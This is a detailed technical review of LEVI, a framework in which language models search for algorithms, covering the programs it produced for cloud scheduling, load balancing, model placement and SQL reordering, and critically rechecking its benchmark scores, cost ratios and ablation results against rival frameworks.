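The hit rate is the share of text that the model can reuse. Cutting the running time from one second to zero adds only 0.025 to the score, about as much as raising the hit rate by 2.6 percentage points.

In Prism, several language models share a pool of GPUs. Each model takes up a fixed amount of memory, and the KV caches compete for the rest. Xing, Qiao and colleagues, in *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a post on the ADRS blog, explain that nobody can predict exactly how much cache a model will need, because that depends on how long its answers turn out to be. They use a rough guide instead, the KV pressure ratio. In the version LEVI worked with, it is:

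pressure = sum of (request rate ÷ latency target) ÷ free memory

If a GPU has 20 gigabytes free and holds two models, each with 10 requests per second and a latency target of 5, its pressure is (10 ÷ 5 + 10 ÷ 5) ÷ 20, or 0.2. The program tries to minimize the highest pressure on any GPU.

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as taking an item out of stock and charging the buyer. If two transactions change the same record, one has to wait for the other. A good schedule keeps such pairs apart and fills the gap with unrelated work. Cheng and colleagues used five workloads of 500 transactions each, and their simulator counts every operation as one unit of time. The best published method, Shortest Makespan First, repeatedly samples a few waiting transactions and adds the one that lengthens the schedule least. It doesn't need to know every transaction's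 reads and writes beforehand, whereas in LEVI's version of the problem the program gets the whole batch in advance.

The spot problems are about using spare cloud capacity, which cloud companies sell as "spot" machines at 60 to 90 percent off but can take back at any moment. "On-demand" machines cost full price and stay available. Another ADRS post titled *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, by Li, Xia and colleagues, gives the example of a job that needs 40 hours of computing within 60 hours. A spot machine costs about $25 an hour and an on-demand machine about $98, so a policy could save at most about 74 percent. Every move to a new machine loses 20 minutes. A policy that misses a deadline is invalid.

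In Spot-M, the program also chooses which region to run the job in. Li and colleagues report that spot prices differ by up to 30 percent between regions, but moving a job means paying a transfer fee and setting it up again. In both spot problems, the program has to act without knowing when spot machines will be available, while in the other five it has all its input at the start.

### Which programs the paper prints

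Tanveer's appendices contain four programs that LEVI found, for Spot-S, EPLB, Prism and LLM-SQL. Three come from the runs behind LEVI's published scores. The EPLB program comes from the lowest-scoring of three separate 50-cent runs. The paper includes no program for Cloudcast, transaction scheduling or Spot-M. Readers can therefore inspect the winning programs for only Spot-S and LLM-SQL, two of the six problems on which LEVI beat the published results.

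The four printed programs are 80 to 195 lines long, and they support Cheng and colleagues' view that people can check code this short by reading it. A reader can follow how each program works, and none contains stored answers or code that recognizes a particular test. But all four differ from their descriptions, and each has a weakness that isn't reflected in its score.

### The spot-scheduling program

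The Spot-S program makes a new decision at every time step. Its central rule, which the language model that wrote it named the "Point of No Return," is to use an on-demand machine once

time left ≤ work left + restart overhead + one time step.

If a time step is 10 minutes, the program commits the 40-hour job with 20-minute restarts to an on-demand machine when 40 hours and 30 minutes remain before the deadline and all 40 hours of work are left, or when 10 hours and 30 minutes remain and 10 hours of work are left. The one exception is a job already running on a spot machine, which stays there until the cloud company takes the machine back.

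Before that point, the program uses a spot machine whenever one is available. If none is available, a job on an on-demand machine stays there. A job with no machine waits while the time left is more than 1.1 times the work left, plus one restart and two time steps.

The code contains another check for when a job is on an on-demand machine and a spot machine becomes available. It allows the switch only if the time left is more than the work left plus the restart overhead plus one time step. But the program reaches this check only if the same condition has already been met in the central rule, and none of the numbers change in between. The check therefore always succeeds, and the line after it, commented "Too risky to switch," can never run. Tanveer still describes this refusal as part of the policy.

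A comment in the code describes "a strict check" at this point, but the check needs to be stricter. Suppose a job on an on-demand machine has 10 hours of work left and 10 hours and 35 minutes until its deadline. A spot machine becomes available, and the program switches to it. The restart takes 20 minutes, which leaves 10 hours and 15 minutes. If the cloud company immediately takes the machine back, restarting on an on-demand machine takes another 20 minutes. That leaves 9 hours and 55 minutes for 10 hours of work, so the job finishes five minutes late.

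*Can't Be Late* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this scheduling problem, avoids this by leaving time for two restarts. If a job has no machine and the time left is less than the work left plus twice the restart overhead, its safety rule moves the job to an on-demand machine and keeps it there. LEVI's rule gives the same protection only if a time step is at least as long as a restart. The program got a valid score, so either the simulator's time steps were long enough or the tests never produced this sequence of events.

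The rest of the program is also close to earlier policies. Wu and colleagues' greedy policy waits for spot machines until its safety rule applies, and then stays on an on-demand machine to the end. Their better policy, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule, so that half the work is complete when half the time has passed. This is the same as requiring the time left to be at least 1.5 times the work left, because the example job starts with 60 hours for 40 hours of work. If no spot machine ever appears, the three policies behave like this:

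| Policy | Waits while the time left is more than | When it starts an on-demand machine |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | work left + 40 minutes | After 19 hours 20 minutes |
| LEVI's program | 1.1 × work left + 40 minutes | After 15 hours 20 minutes |
| Uniform Progress | 1.5 × work left | Almost immediately |

LEVI's program is therefore like the greedy policy with a reserve of 10 percent of the remaining work. Unlike the greedy policy, it can return to spot machines after using an on-demand one. Uniform Progress can also return, but only once it is far enough ahead of schedule to absorb two restarts. LEVI's program has no such condition, so with a series of short-lived spot machines, the job could lose 20 minutes on every switch until it runs out of spare time.

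Tanveer contrasts LEVI's program with the simpler greedy policies that earlier frameworks converged on. But the GEPA program that Cheng and colleagues describe is more elaborate than LEVI's. It records how long recent spot machines lasted, looks for trends in availability and sometimes turns down a spot machine that it predicts will disappear. LEVI's program keeps no history, yet its score was slightly higher than GEPA's best published score.

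### The load-balancing program

According to comments in the EPLB program, the problem has 64 experts and 288 slots, with nine slots on each GPU, which makes 32 GPUs. The program gives every expert one copy, then divides the other 224 slots in proportion to the square root of each expert's load. An expert with four times the load of another gets about twice as many extra copies, so each of its copies still has more than twice as much work. Dividing the slots in proportion to the load itself would spread the work more evenly.

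These shares are rarely whole numbers, so the program rounds them down and gives the leftover slots to the experts with the largest fractional parts. This is Hamilton's method, an 18th-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Cheng and colleagues report that GEPA also found it for EPLB. In one of their experiments, a search found the method only after the researchers added a hint about proportional allocation.

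To place the copies, the program lines up the busiest expert, the least busy, the second busiest, the second least busy and so on, keeping all the copies of an expert together. It puts the first copy in a slot and each following copy 31 slots further on, wrapping around at the end. Because 31 and 288 have no common factor, this fills each of the 288 slots once. In the first layer of the model, the first GPU gets the copies at positions 0, 28, 56, 93, 121, 158, 186, 223 and 251 in the line. These positions are almost evenly spaced, so the GPU gets a mixture of busy and quiet experts.

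The program doesn't take a logarithm or calculate the matrix eigenvalues or eigenvectors that spectral methods use, although its header calls the method "Spectral-Inspired Balanced Partitioning" and describes it as logarithmic. Tanveer repeats both terms. The "circular zig-zag" in the description is the fixed step of 31, which never changes direction. Tanveer is right, though, that this is a different kind of algorithm from greedy bin-packing, which puts each copy on the least loaded GPU, because LEVI's program never adds up the load on a GPU.

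The fixed step also ties the program to the benchmark's hardware. If one of the 32 GPUs failed, 279 slots would remain, which is 9 × 31. Steps of 31 would then keep landing on the same nine slots, and the program would crash a few lines later. A greedy program that checks each GPU's load wouldn't have this problem.

### The model-placement program

The Prism program begins by sorting the models by demand per gigabyte. It places them one at a time, always on the GPU that would have the most free memory afterward. It then spends 1.5 seconds trying to relieve whichever GPU has the highest pressure:

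1. It looks for a model it can move from that GPU to another one.
2. If no move helps, it looks for a model it can swap with one on another GPU.
3. If no swap helps, it picks two GPUs at random and tries to move a random model from one to the other.

In the first two steps, the program makes a move or swap only if both GPUs end up with less pressure than the worst GPU had before. For the random move, it checks only that the model fits. It keeps a copy of the best placement so far and returns it at the end.

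The program is a local search that makes a random move when it gets stuck. Tanveer describes it as simulated annealing with "the standard Metropolis criterion" and geometric cooling, but the program doesn't use that criterion and has no temperature to cool. Under the Metropolis criterion, a search accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high, and geometric cooling repeatedly shrinks it by a constant factor. The label may come from the program's header, which contains the phrase "Simulated Annealing / Local Search."

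The description also gets two smaller points wrong. In the description, the opening step chooses the GPU with the lowest resulting pressure, but the code compares only free memory. Swaps are also limited to the GPU with the lowest pressure in the description, while the code tries the other GPUs in random order.

A more serious problem is that the program can leave out a model without returning an error. When a model doesn't fit on any GPU, the code's fallback repeats the memory test that just failed, so it can never place the model. For example, two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold three models that need 30, 30 and 60 gigabytes if the two small models share a GPU. But if the small models come first in the sorted order, the program puts one on each GPU, which leaves 50 gigabytes free on each and no room for the large model. The program then returns only the two small models. According to a comment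 in the code, this "should not happen given constraints," which may be true of the benchmark but isn't true in general.

OpenEvolve had already found the main idea. Xing and colleagues started it from their own greedy method, which places the most demanding models first and puts each on the GPU with the lowest current pressure. OpenEvolve added single-model moves, then swaps if no move helped, and accepted only changes that reduced the highest pressure. LEVI's program has the same two steps in the same order and adds random moves, but the benchmark gives no evidence that the random moves help. In the March post, Tanveer reports the same Prism score for LEVI and all three rivals.

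### The table-reordering program

The LLM-SQL program chooses one column order for the whole table. For each column, it squares the number of times each value occurs and adds up the squares. A column with 50 rows of "yes" and 50 of "no" gets 5,000, while a column with 100 different values gets 100. The column with the highest total goes first. The program then keeps adding whichever column gives the most repetition when combined with the columns already chosen, looking at no more than ten candidates at a time.

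Tanveer calls this a hybrid strategy because the program tries every possible order for small tables. By default, though, a small table has at most two columns, so there are at most two orders to try.

The published human method, greedy recursive grouping, is more flexible. According to Cheng and colleagues, it can order columns differently for different rows, and it gives more weight to long values. LEVI's program ignores length, so it may put a yes-or-no column first, even though a repeated product description saves the model far more processing than a repeated "yes."

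The way the program sorts rows looks like a mistake. It sorts the table by the first column, then by the second, and so on to the last, with the most common values at the top each time. Every new sort takes priority over the earlier ones, so the last column ends up mattering most. Reusing text from the start of a row requires the opposite. Take five movies with genre as the first column, language as the second and a unique title as the third:

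| Row | The program's order | Sorting from the last column to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drama, English | drama, English |
| 2 | drama, English | drama, English |
| 3 | comedy, English | drama, French |
| 4 | drama, French | comedy, English |
| 5 | comedy, French | comedy, French |

Only one row in the program's order has the same genre as the row above it, compared with three in the other order. Cheng and colleagues define the hit rate by what consecutive rows share, so the program's order should score lower. Yet LEVI beat every published result on this problem, which suggests that row order has little effect in the benchmark, possibly because the simulated cache keeps all earlier rows and not just the previous one.

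The program's header lists several errors to avoid, and Tanveer attributes each one to an earlier candidate that failed. This fits LEVI's practice of adding lessons from failed programs to its prompts. But the list does not reliably describe the code. According to one entry, the program uses threads instead of separate processes, but the code loads the tools for threads and never uses them.

### Novelty and use outside the benchmark

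The resemblances to earlier work don't prove that LEVI's models copied it, because a model that derives an algorithm may write the same code as one that reproduces it from training data. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when OpenEvolve, starting from a random scheduler, arrived at Shortest Makespan First. They concluded that the method was probably in the language model's training data. The same could be true of LEVI's spot-scheduling program, since *Can't Be Late* came out before the models that LEVI used. The algorithm's origin matters for the claim that cheap models can discover new algorithms, though it hardly matters to a company that only wants a cheaper schedule.

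A program's behavior on new inputs is easier to check. Li and colleagues found that a policy evolved on a single pattern of spot availability failed on other workloads, so they used about 30 percent of their availability records during the search and tested the final policy on records covering different deadlines, regions and GPU types. Varying the hardware in the same way would expose the flaw in LEVI's EPLB program, which would crash in a test with 31 GPUs.

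## LEVI's scores and costs against published runs

To compare LEVI with five other frameworks, Tanveer ran LEVI on the seven problems and took the other frameworks' scores from earlier papers. The rivals used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Tanveer's table leaves out a few of their best published scores. Lower is better on Cloudcast, and higher is better on the rest:

| Problem | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve | EvoX | LEVI |
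|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 645.72 | 707.82 | 812.74 | 637.10 | 623.69 | **578.10** |
| EPLB | 0.1445 | 0.1272 | 0.1272 | 0.1453 | 0.1453 | **0.1523** |
| LLM-SQL | 0.7134 | 0.7258 | 0.7212 | 0.7750 | 0.7300 | **0.7985** |
| Prism | 26.23 | 26.24 | 26.26 | **26.37** | 26.26 | 26.26 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,984.1 | 4,273.5 | 4,329.0 | 4,348.0 | 4,347.83 | **4,464.29** |
| Spot-M | 62.2 | 66.7 | 63.6 | – | – | **72.4** |
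| Spot-S | 51.4 | 42.5 | 45.6 | – | – | **51.7** |

LEVI has the best score on six problems and trails AdaEvolve on Prism, 26.26 to 26.37. Its routes for Cloudcast cost 7.3 percent less than EvoX's. It scores 4.8 percent higher than the best rival on EPLB, 3.0 percent higher on LLM-SQL and 2.7 percent higher on transaction scheduling. On the two spot problems, which are scored by percentage saved, LEVI leads by 5.7 points with several regions and by 0.3 with one. AdaEvolve and EvoX have no spot scores, so LEVI beat three rivals on those two problems and all five on the other four.

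LEVI's lead on transaction scheduling is more impressive than it looks as a percentage. Each score in that row is one million divided by a whole number, which is probably the schedule's total running time in the simulator. If so, LEVI's schedule takes 224 time units, while those of AdaEvolve, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve take 230, 230 and 231. Those three frameworks, all using frontier models, came within one unit of each other, and LEVI's schedule is six units shorter than the best of them.

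### Rival scores missing from the table

The most important omission from Tanveer's table is EvoX's best score on Prism. Liu and colleagues ran EvoX three times with each model, and its best Prism scores were 26.26 with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 30.52 with GPT-5. The table lists the Gemini score, which looks like a mistake because the same row uses EvoX's GPT-5 score for transaction scheduling. With 30.52 instead, LEVI still leads on six problems, but its Prism score is 14 percent below the best rival's rather than 0.4 percent.

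EvoX's higher score also undermines the explanation Tanveer gave in the March post for the near-tie on Prism, which was that the problem "admits a single dominant solution." EvoX found a better solution, a program that guesses a limit on the pressure, tries to pack all the models within it, and adjusts the guess by binary search.

This works because a fixed limit P turns Prism into ordinary bin packing. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory stays within the limit when

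sum of (request rate ÷ latency target + P × model size) ≤ 80 × P.

Each model now has a single size and each GPU a single capacity, so standard packing rules apply. EvoX's three GPT-5 runs averaged 27.67, which is consistent with one run scoring 30.52 and the other two about 26.2, so the better algorithm is probably hard to find. LEVI's varied archive and paradigm shifts are meant to find new kinds of algorithms, but on this problem LEVI ended up with the same moves and swaps as OpenEvolve.

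The other missing scores matter less because none of them beats LEVI's. *AdaEvolve* lists better results for OpenEvolve than Tanveer's table does: 667.1 on Cloudcast, 0.736 on LLM-SQL and 4,329 on transaction scheduling. It also lists 4,167 for GEPA on transaction scheduling. Cheng and colleagues reached 0.7755 on LLM-SQL, slightly above the best rival score in the table, by starting OpenEvolve's islands from several different kinds of program. When every island started from the published human method, the score never passed 0.74.

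### The cost of a run

Tanveer gives one budget per problem for the rivals and one for LEVI:

| Problem | Rivals | LEVI | Rivals' budget ÷ LEVI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | $15 | $4.50 | 3.3 |
| EPLB | $15 | $4.50 | 3.3 |
| Prism | $15 | $4.50 | 3.3 |
| LLM-SQL | $20 | $4.50 | 4.4 |
| Spot-M | $25 | $4.50 | 5.6 |
| Spot-S | $30 | $4.50 | 6.7 |
| Transaction scheduling | $20 | $12.50 | 1.6 |
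| All seven | $140 | $39.50 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline cost savings of 3.3 to 6.7 times leave out transaction scheduling, for which Tanveer extended LEVI's run. The March post includes that problem, at a cost of $13, and gives a range of 1.5 to 6.7 times. LEVI's largest saving is on Spot-S, where its lead in score is smallest.

The paper gives two different budgets for LEVI on Cloudcast, $4.50 in the main table and $3.00 in the list of settings for each problem. With the lower figure, the saving would be fivefold on Cloudcast and 3.7-fold over all seven problems.

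The paper also claims a 35-fold saving on LLM-SQL. LEVI passed the leading framework's score after spending about $0.50, compared with $20 for its rivals. That is a ratio of 40, which Tanveer reports as "over 35x." The $0.50 covers LEVI's run only until it took the lead, while the $20 covers a rival's entire run. A rival that reached its best score halfway through would have spent only $10 by then. However, in the one LLM-SQL run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, OpenEvolve was still improving at iteration 97 of 100.

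The rivals' budgets match the upper limits that Cheng and colleagues gave and are not measured costs. The same paper also puts a Cloudcast run at under $10 and an LLM-SQL run at under $7. With those figures, LEVI's saving is at most 2.2-fold on Cloudcast and 1.6-fold on LLM-SQL, and the claimed 35-fold saving falls to at most 14-fold. The LLM-SQL run used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older than the models that produced the scores in the table.

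Using a single budget for all five rivals also hides large differences in their costs. Cheng and colleagues tested only OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, but Tanveer also applies their budget limits to AdaEvolve and EvoX. Liu and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a set score on the problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. With GPT-5, EvoX and GEPA each needed less than $1, ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve $15.40.

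Other features of the comparison make LEVI's saving look too small. Most of the rival scores are the best of six runs, three with each model. Reproducing EvoX's Cloudcast score might therefore mean paying for several runs, while Tanveer traces each of LEVI's scores to a single production run.

LEVI's $39.50 covers only those production runs, at OpenRouter's list prices. It excludes the experiments that led to LEVI's design and settings. Many of those experiments ran on computers from a Google program for researchers. The budgets from Cheng and colleagues also cover single runs and exclude the work of setting up a problem, which typically took them between a few hours and a few days.

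For a user choosing a framework, the price of one run matters more than the cost of developing the framework. LEVI's runs were probably cheaper on most of the problems, but the ratios in the table are closer to upper limits than to estimates.

### Differences other than the harness

The March post includes the caveat that the frameworks in this comparison differ in models, budgets and harness. The scores therefore can't show how much of LEVI's lead comes from its harness. The other frameworks used stronger models, which makes LEVI's result more striking, but LEVI had other advantages.

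The runs differed in the number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues and the AdaEvolve and EvoX teams all stopped each run after 100 iterations, while LEVI stopped when it had spent its budget. At the default settings, $4.50 pays for about 2,500 model calls, or 25 times as many, according to the estimate in the section on LEVI's design. Making many cheap attempts is central to Tanveer's approach, but the rival frameworks could also run for longer on cheap models.

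It is unclear whether more iterations would have helped them. In *AdaEvolve*, GEPA's score on a circle-packing problem rose from 2.628 after 100 model calls to about 2.636 after 150, which matched the best result of any framework. But on the triangle problem, Liu and colleagues found that GEPA stopped improving after about 20 iterations.

LEVI emphasizes Qwen but also used a larger model. On five of the seven problems, Tanveer split the ordinary mutations between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. MiMo has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion at a time, while Qwen has 30 billion and uses 3 billion. The two cost almost the same through OpenRouter.

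Cloudcast is the only one of LEVI's six wins in which Qwen, a 30-billion-parameter model, made all the ordinary mutations. Prism was the only other run that used Qwen alone for them, and LEVI didn't win on it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that cheap models are good enough than that small models are.

Tanveer also adapted LEVI's archive to each problem:

| Problem | What the archive measured |
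|---|---|
| Cloudcast | Loops, branches and arithmetic, plus five cost figures for different clouds |
| EPLB | Nesting of loops, number of paths through the code and arithmetic, plus running time and results on three workloads |
| LLM-SQL | Nesting of loops, comparisons, function calls and branches |
| Prism | Nesting of loops, branches, comparisons and uses of list or table entries |
| Spot-S | Number of paths through the code, comparisons, arithmetic and branches, plus results for tight and loose deadlines |
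| Spot-M | Five custom measurements of how the program switches between states |

By contrast, Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve with default settings, and the AdaEvolve team used the same settings for every problem. OpenEvolve lets users choose what its archive measures, but Cheng and colleagues kept the defaults, complexity and diversity.

Tanveer's choices are legitimate, because LEVI lets users make them. But they take time and some knowledge of the problem, which the $4.50 doesn't include. The custom measurements for Spot-M may also have contributed to one of LEVI's larger leads. A fairer test would adjust every framework equally, or run LEVI with its default measurements throughout.

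EPLB and LLM-SQL both reward speed, so the computer that runs the programs can affect the score. Cheng and colleagues had to isolate their EPLB experiments so that other work on the machine didn't distort the timing. Tanveer copied the rivals' scores from their papers instead of timing their programs alongside LEVI's. On LLM-SQL, LEVI leads AdaEvolve by 0.0235, about what a program gains by cutting its running time from one second to zero. A faster computer could explain some of that lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

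Luck could also affect the scores, because the same framework can do much better in one run than in another. With GPT-5, OpenEvolve averaged 926.9 on Cloudcast over three runs, with a standard deviation of 170.7 and a best result of 729.8. The main table has a single LEVI score for each problem rather than an average, so a user can't tell how often a $4.50 run would do as well.

The comparison leaves out three of the ten problems that Cheng and colleagues studied: repairing faulty network measurements, controlling network congestion and improving a team of AI agents. On the two network problems, the same program can score differently each time it runs. LEVI might do worse on these because it has no documented way to retest a stored program that scored well by luck.

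### The ADRS leaderboard

The March post uses a different scale, on which scores run from 0 to 100. It matches the one on ADRS's *Leaderboard*, which in March 2026 had rows for four frameworks and for the best human-designed methods. LEVI's scores from the post compare with them as follows:

| Problem | LEVI | AutoEvolve | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 100.0 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 100.0 |
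| EPLB | 74.6 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| LLM-SQL | 78.3 | 76.4 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.7 |
| Prism | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Transaction scheduling | 71.1 | 70.6 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Spot-M | 72.4 | 70.0 | 62.2 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Spot-S | 51.7 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 42.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 |
| **Average** | **76.5** | **74.1** | **71.9** | **70.6** | **67.4** | **59.4** |

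LEVI's average is 2.4 points above the previous best, AutoEvolve's 74.1 on the same seven problems. Tanveer gives the lead as 4.6 points, treating GEPA's 71.9 as the previous best. The post's table omits AutoEvolve, the ADRS group's own entry, although the leaderboard dates its results to December 6, 2025, more than three months before the post.

LEVI still beats AutoEvolve on six problems and ties it on Prism, but its lead over the best rival falls from 5.8 points to 1.9 on LLM-SQL, from 5.7 to 2.4 on Spot-M, and from 1.1 to 0.5 on transaction scheduling. The Spot-M correction also applies to the research paper, because the spot scores in its main table are the same percentages as on the leaderboard.

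AutoEvolve averages 75.9 on the leaderboard itself, but that average includes the problem of repairing network measurements, on which Tanveer didn't test LEVI. It therefore can't be compared with LEVI's 76.5.

LEVI and the human method both score 100 on Cloudcast, but LEVI's routes are cheaper. Their total fees are 578.10, which is 7.7 percent less than the 626.24 that Cheng and colleagues report for the human method. Tanveer interprets LEVI's 100 as a sign that the problem is "fully solved," although the human method's 100 left room for cheaper routes.

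The scale probably stops at the human result. GEPA's fees of 645.72 correspond to a score of 96.6, and OpenEvolve's 667.1 to a score of 92.9. These two points and the human result lie on a straight line, which would give LEVI about 108 if the scale continued. A score of 100 therefore means "at least as good as the human method", and better routes may exist. EvoX's fees of 623.69 would also score 100.

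The scale understates LEVI's result here. If its Cloudcast score were counted as 108, LEVI's average would be about 77.7 and its lead over AutoEvolve would be about 3.6 points.

The leaderboard and the research papers don't always use the same runs. ShinkaEvolve beats OpenEvolve on transaction scheduling in the paper's table but loses to it on the leaderboard. Its Cloudcast score of 72.0 also doesn't fit the straight line relating fees to scores if its fees were 812.74. Small differences between frameworks on either scale may therefore depend on which run someone chose to report.

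When Tanveer's paper came out in May 2026, LEVI's scores beat every result in the AdaEvolve and EvoX papers and on the March ADRS leaderboard, except on Prism, where EvoX had the best score, 30.52. LEVI's documentation refers readers to the leaderboard for full results, but the March version had no row for LEVI. ADRS accepts submissions through GitHub.

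## Tests with the same model and with parts removed

LEVI and its rivals used different models in the published-score comparison, so Tanveer also ran the frameworks on the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each framework continued until 750 of its candidates had run successfully. Tanveer ran each framework three times with different random numbers and averaged the results.

The test covered two of the seven problems, transaction scheduling and single-region spot scheduling. In the March post, Tanveer compared LEVI with OpenEvolve and GEPA. The May paper added ShinkaEvolve and gave a new transaction score for LEVI. On the leaderboard's scale of 0 to 100, the average final scores were:

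| Framework | Transactions, March | Transactions, May | Spot, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEVI | 64.9 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| OpenEvolve | 59.9 | 59.9 | 43.2 |
| GEPA | 54.4 | 54.4 | 37.5 |

Tanveer doesn't state ShinkaEvolve's final score but reports that no rival reached 62 on transactions.

These results are better evidence for LEVI's harness than the published scores, because every framework used the same model. The other frameworks' scores also dropped more without frontier models. On the leaderboard, OpenEvolve scored 70.0 on transactions and GEPA 67.7, so they scored 10 and 13 points lower with Qwen, even though they tested far more candidates. LEVI's main run, which used MiMo and Gemini as well as Qwen, scored 71.1, only 3.5 points above its May score with Qwen alone.

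The harness didn't fully replace the stronger model, though. With Qwen alone, LEVI roughly matched GEPA's frontier-model score on transactions and stayed below OpenEvolve's.

### Differences between the March and May results

LEVI's transaction score rose by 2.7 points between March and May, while both rival scores were unchanged to one decimal place. Tanveer probably ran LEVI again and reused the old rival runs. LEVI was still changing then, so the higher score may come from a better version. It may also come from luck, since Qwen-only runs of LEVI on this problem ranged from 65.6 to 69.7 in Tanveer's other tests.

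Tanveer may also have changed how Qwen was run. In March, Tanveer described a locally served model, but the May paper attributes every call to OpenRouter, which can't be true of the rival runs if their scores date from March. Comparing a newer LEVI with older rival runs also favors LEVI, so its 5.0-point lead over OpenEvolve in March is a safer figure than the 7.7-point lead in May.

The spot scores are harder to interpret. In Tanveer's later tests with parts of LEVI removed, the complete version averaged 50.2 with Qwen alone, not 44.9. Tanveer also put the score before any optimization at about 42. GEPA's 37.5 is lower, which shouldn't be possible if it started from the same program, because a search returns the best program it has seen. Either the frameworks had different starting programs or the test changed between March and May.

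Tanveer says GEPA did poorly on transactions because the problem returns a single score, while GEPA relies on comparing results across many test cases. But GEPA also came last on the spot problem, which runs each policy through 1,080 simulations.

Counting only successful evaluations probably helped OpenEvolve, which produced many broken programs with Qwen. If half of its programs had failed, it would have had 1,500 attempts. Tanveer chose this rule to be fair to OpenEvolve, and also cut the number of earlier programs in its prompts from five to two to make them manageable for Qwen. However, the rule means the test doesn't measure which framework gets the best score per dollar.

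### Claims that LEVI is 12 and 15 times faster

Tanveer reports that on spot scheduling, LEVI came close to its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach the same level. The 12-fold claim comes from this comparison. On transactions, Tanveer reports that LEVI passed every rival's final score within about 50 evaluations. The rivals ran for 750, 15 times as many.

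The 15-fold figure is based on a rival's entire run, although Tanveer also reports that the rivals stopped improving early. If OpenEvolve had reached its final score at evaluation 300, LEVI would have been six times faster. The 12-fold figure is based on the two frameworks reaching a similar score. Their final spot scores in March were only 1.7 points apart, so a slightly lower target could greatly reduce the number of evaluations OpenEvolve needed.

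Both claims also depend on what LEVI did in its first 50 evaluations. By default, LEVI produces 84 programs in a seed phase before it lays out the archive. LEVI's documentation describes the evaluation count only as "total evaluations run," so it's unclear whether the count includes the seed phase.

If the seed phase does count, LEVI may still have been generating seed variants at evaluation 50. Its lead would then have come from sampling varied programs, because the archive didn't exist yet. But failed programs don't count, so the seed phase could have ended sooner, at about evaluation 50 if 60 percent of the 84 programs worked.

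If the evaluation count excludes the seed phase, LEVI had tested up to 84 programs before evaluation 1, and evaluation 50 could have been its 134th. The 12-fold advantage would then shrink to about 4.5-fold and the 15-fold advantage to about 5.6-fold.

LEVI's optional prompt tuning could have added more uncounted work before the search started. Tanveer's list of benchmark settings doesn't include prompt tuning, but LEVI's documentation gives the script for the spot problem as a working example of it, so some spot runs may have used it.

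LEVI's early lead is therefore stronger evidence for its seed phase than for its archive. The later part of the transaction runs is better evidence for the main loop. LEVI reached a score of 62 within the first 100 evaluations and rose to 67.6 by the end, while its rivals leveled off.

### Removing the seed phase

Tanveer then tested LEVI without its seed phase and, separately, with a simpler descriptor. Each run lasted for about 1,250 successful evaluations and used only Qwen:

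| Problem | Version | Final scores of the three runs | Average | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Complete | 67.44, 67.66, 69.70 | 68.3 | – |
| Transactions | No seed phase | 65.40, 63.14, 59.97 | 62.8 | 3.1 |
| Transactions | Simpler descriptor | 68.11, 67.89, 68.11 | 68.0 | 0.3 |
| Spot | Complete | 50.35, 49.62, 50.65 | 50.2 | – |
| Spot | No seed phase | 42.52, 42.16, 42.16 | 42.3 | 24 |
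| Spot | Simpler descriptor | 49.30, 44.09, 42.29 | 45.2 | 2.3 |

The t column shows how large each version's difference from the complete one is compared with the variation between runs. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs, the formula is:

t = difference between the averages ÷ √(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3)

With three runs of each version, t has to exceed about 2.8 for a difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The threshold rises to as much as 4.3 when one version's scores vary much more than the other's. Tanveer reports standard deviations but not t-values. The standard deviations are about 18 percent smaller than the usual estimates because Tanveer divided the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two.

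Removing the seed phase clearly hurt LEVI on the spot problem. All three runs without it finished near the starting point and made almost no progress after evaluation 100. On transactions, every complete run beat every run without seeds, but the result is borderline (t = 3.1) because the runs without seeds varied widely.

The seed phase may account for most of LEVI's lead over the other frameworks. On transactions, removing it lowered LEVI's score by 5.4 points, while LEVI led OpenEvolve by 7.7 points in the same-model test. On the spot problem, LEVI without seeds scored 42.3, slightly below OpenEvolve's 43.2 in March, even though LEVI had more evaluations. These comparisons are rough because the spot test may have changed after March.

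The version without seeds also spread its archive cells evenly instead of basing them on the seed programs, so the loss could come from worse starting programs, worse cell placement or both. Tanveer could have separated the two by keeping the seed programs and spreading the cells evenly, but the paper reports no such test.

The final archives suggest that the starting programs mattered more. On the spot problem, the three runs without seeds filled most of their cells, ending with 128 programs out of a maximum of about 150, but the programs were poor. Tanveer had predicted in the March post that most evenly spaced cells would never receive a program.

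The version without seeds also had the most varied archives. To measure variety, Tanveer used an OpenAI model to turn each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs got similar lists. He then calculated the average distance between programs in the same archive. On the spot problem, this distance was 0.146 without seeds and 0.068 with the simpler descriptor, with the complete version in between. The version without seeds had the lowest scores, so a varied archive isn't enough if the programs in it are bad.

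On transactions, Tanveer found that every program in all nine final archives was a greedy method that tries to avoid conflicts between transactions. So the seeds can't have helped by keeping several kinds of algorithm in the archive until the end. They more likely helped by giving the search a better greedy program to start from. The finding also weakens Tanveer's March explanation of LEVI's lead on transactions, because LEVI too settled on one family of algorithms. In March, Tanveer described greedy methods, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms as all viable on this problem and suggested that the rivals had settled on one family too early.

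### Simplifying the descriptor

The complete version in this test placed programs by six features of their code:

- the number of paths through the program
- comparisons
- arithmetic operations
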